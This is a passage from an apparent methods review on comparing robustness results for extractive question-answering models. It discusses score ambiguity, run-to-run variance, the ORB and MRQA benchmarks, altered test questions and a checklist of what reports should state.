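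Some papers don't make clear whether a gain is a relative percentage or a number of percentage points. In *ORB*, Dua, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2019) write that changing how they sampled the training data improved results on several datasets "by 3-4% in EM". On a dataset with an EM of 30, that means about 1 point if the percentage is relative and 3 to 4 points if it is absolute. Fisch and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by describing D-Net's lead over the baseline as 10.7 "absolute points".

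### Variation between runs and between test questions

Fine-tuning a reader twice on the same data gives two slightly different models, because the new output layers start from random values and the training examples come in a random order. Neither Wang and Lee nor Shrivastava and Wang report the spread over repeated runs, so the 0.2-point gain on the full MRQA data may be due only to this variation.

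The choice of test questions adds a second kind of uncertainty, which researchers can estimate from the individual answers. Suppose a new model corrects b answers and spoils c answers on a test of n questions. The gain in EM and its approximate standard error are

gain = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

A new model could gain 2.2 points of EM on 1,000 questions by correcting 22 answers and spoiling none, in which case the standard error of the gain is 0.5 points and the gain is convincing. It could also gain 2.2 points by correcting 100 answers and spoiling 78, but then the standard error is 1.3 points and the gain could easily be chance. The published EM would be the same in both cases, so readers need the individual predictions, or at least the two counts.

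This calculation accounts only for the choice of questions. A team would still have to train each model several times to measure how much of the gain depends on the random seed. The MRQA repository provides part of the data needed, the EM and F1 of every submitted system on every dataset.

### One server for seven datasets

A shared evaluation can remove several of these differences at once. The Open Reading Benchmark (ORB), by Dua and colleagues, is a server that scores a single model on seven datasets. Four of them, SQuAD, NewsQA, DuoRC and DROP, also appear in MRQA. The other three are Quoref, whose questions depend on what pronouns refer to; ROPES, whose questions require applying a cause described in one passage to a new situation; and NarrativeQA, whose questions are about stories. ORB leaves out multiple-choice datasets and any task that involves searching for the passage.

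The ORB server uses each dataset's official scoring and, for several datasets, its hidden test questions. Unlike MRQA, it includes questions whose answers are not spans. Dua and colleagues placed no restrictions on training data, so one model may have been trained on datasets that another was not. ORB scores can therefore be used to compare models' performance, but not how well they transfer to new datasets.

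Scores from ORB and MRQA can't be compared directly. Dua and colleagues trained a BERT-based model on all seven ORB datasets, and it got an F1 of 34.3 on DuoRC's development questions. The MRQA baseline, BERT-Base, scored 54.6 on MRQA's version of DuoRC without any DuoRC training. On DROP, the ORB model scored 23.2 with DROP training and the MRQA baseline scored 34.5 without it. Training on a dataset should not make a model this much worse at it, so the ORB versions are probably harder, since they include free-text answers in DuoRC and calculated numbers in DROP. The ORB baseline was also poorly balanced, because SQuAD seems to have dominated its training.

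The same model's scores also varied between development and test questions. Its F1 on Quoref was 42.7 on the development set and 38.4 on the test set. On ROPES, it was 49.1 on the development set and 56.1 on the test set. Two papers evaluating the same model on ROPES can therefore report scores 7 points apart if one uses the development set and the other uses the test set.

Dua and colleagues also added automatically altered questions. One method swaps the order of two options, so that "David Akers or John Potter" becomes "John Potter or David Akers". Another replaces a name so that the question no longer has an answer. They checked 50 questions from each combination of method and dataset, and kept the combinations in which at least 90 per cent were understandable and had the right answer.

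Scores on the altered questions are also hard to compare with scores on a full dataset. On DROP, the model had an F1 of 48.0 on questions with swapped options and 23.2 on the whole development set. Only questions that offer two options can be altered this way, and those were evidently easier for the model than the rest of DROP, since swapping the options can't have made them easier. Measuring the effect of swapping requires the model's scores on the same questions before and after the change. SQuAD had only 16 questions with swapped options, so one answer was worth more than 6 points of EM.

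A single average would hide the model's weakness on questions with no answer. The model had an F1 of 78.6 on SQuAD 1.1 and 39.2 on SQuAD 2.0, almost exactly half. About half of the SQuAD 2.0 questions have no answer, so the model apparently returned a span nearly every time. It also scored zero or close to it on the questions that Dua and colleagues had altered to have no answer.

Hidden questions also help keep a test out of language models' training data. Kelly and colleagues released about 20 per cent of their questions and kept the rest private, so other researchers must rely on the organisers to run the full test.

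### What a comparable report has to state

Researchers can compare robustness scores across papers only if each paper gives enough detail to reproduce the test. For extractive question answering, a report should state:

- **Data version.** The release or download date, the source and maximum length of the contexts, the kinds of question removed, and the number of questions left.
- **Training data.** The pre-trained model and its size, every dataset used for fine-tuning, and any labelled or unlabelled examples from the target dataset.
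- **Test portion.** Whether the questions come from the development or test set, and whether anyone used them to choose a model or a setting.
- **Scoring.** EM, F1 or a judge model, the treatment of several accepted answers, and whether the average is over questions or datasets.
- **Altered tests.** The number of variants per question, whether the score is the worst, the average or a random one, whether the variants were chosen against the model being tested, and whether the file also contains unaltered questions.
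- **Reference scores.** The score on the same questions before alteration or, for transfer, the score of the same model trained on the target dataset.
- **Baseline.** A baseline that the same team ran with the same code, data version and additional training as the new method.
- **Size of the gain.** Both scores and the difference in points, with any relative percentage labelled as such.
- **Uncertainty.** The number of training runs, the spread of their scores, and the model's answer to each question.
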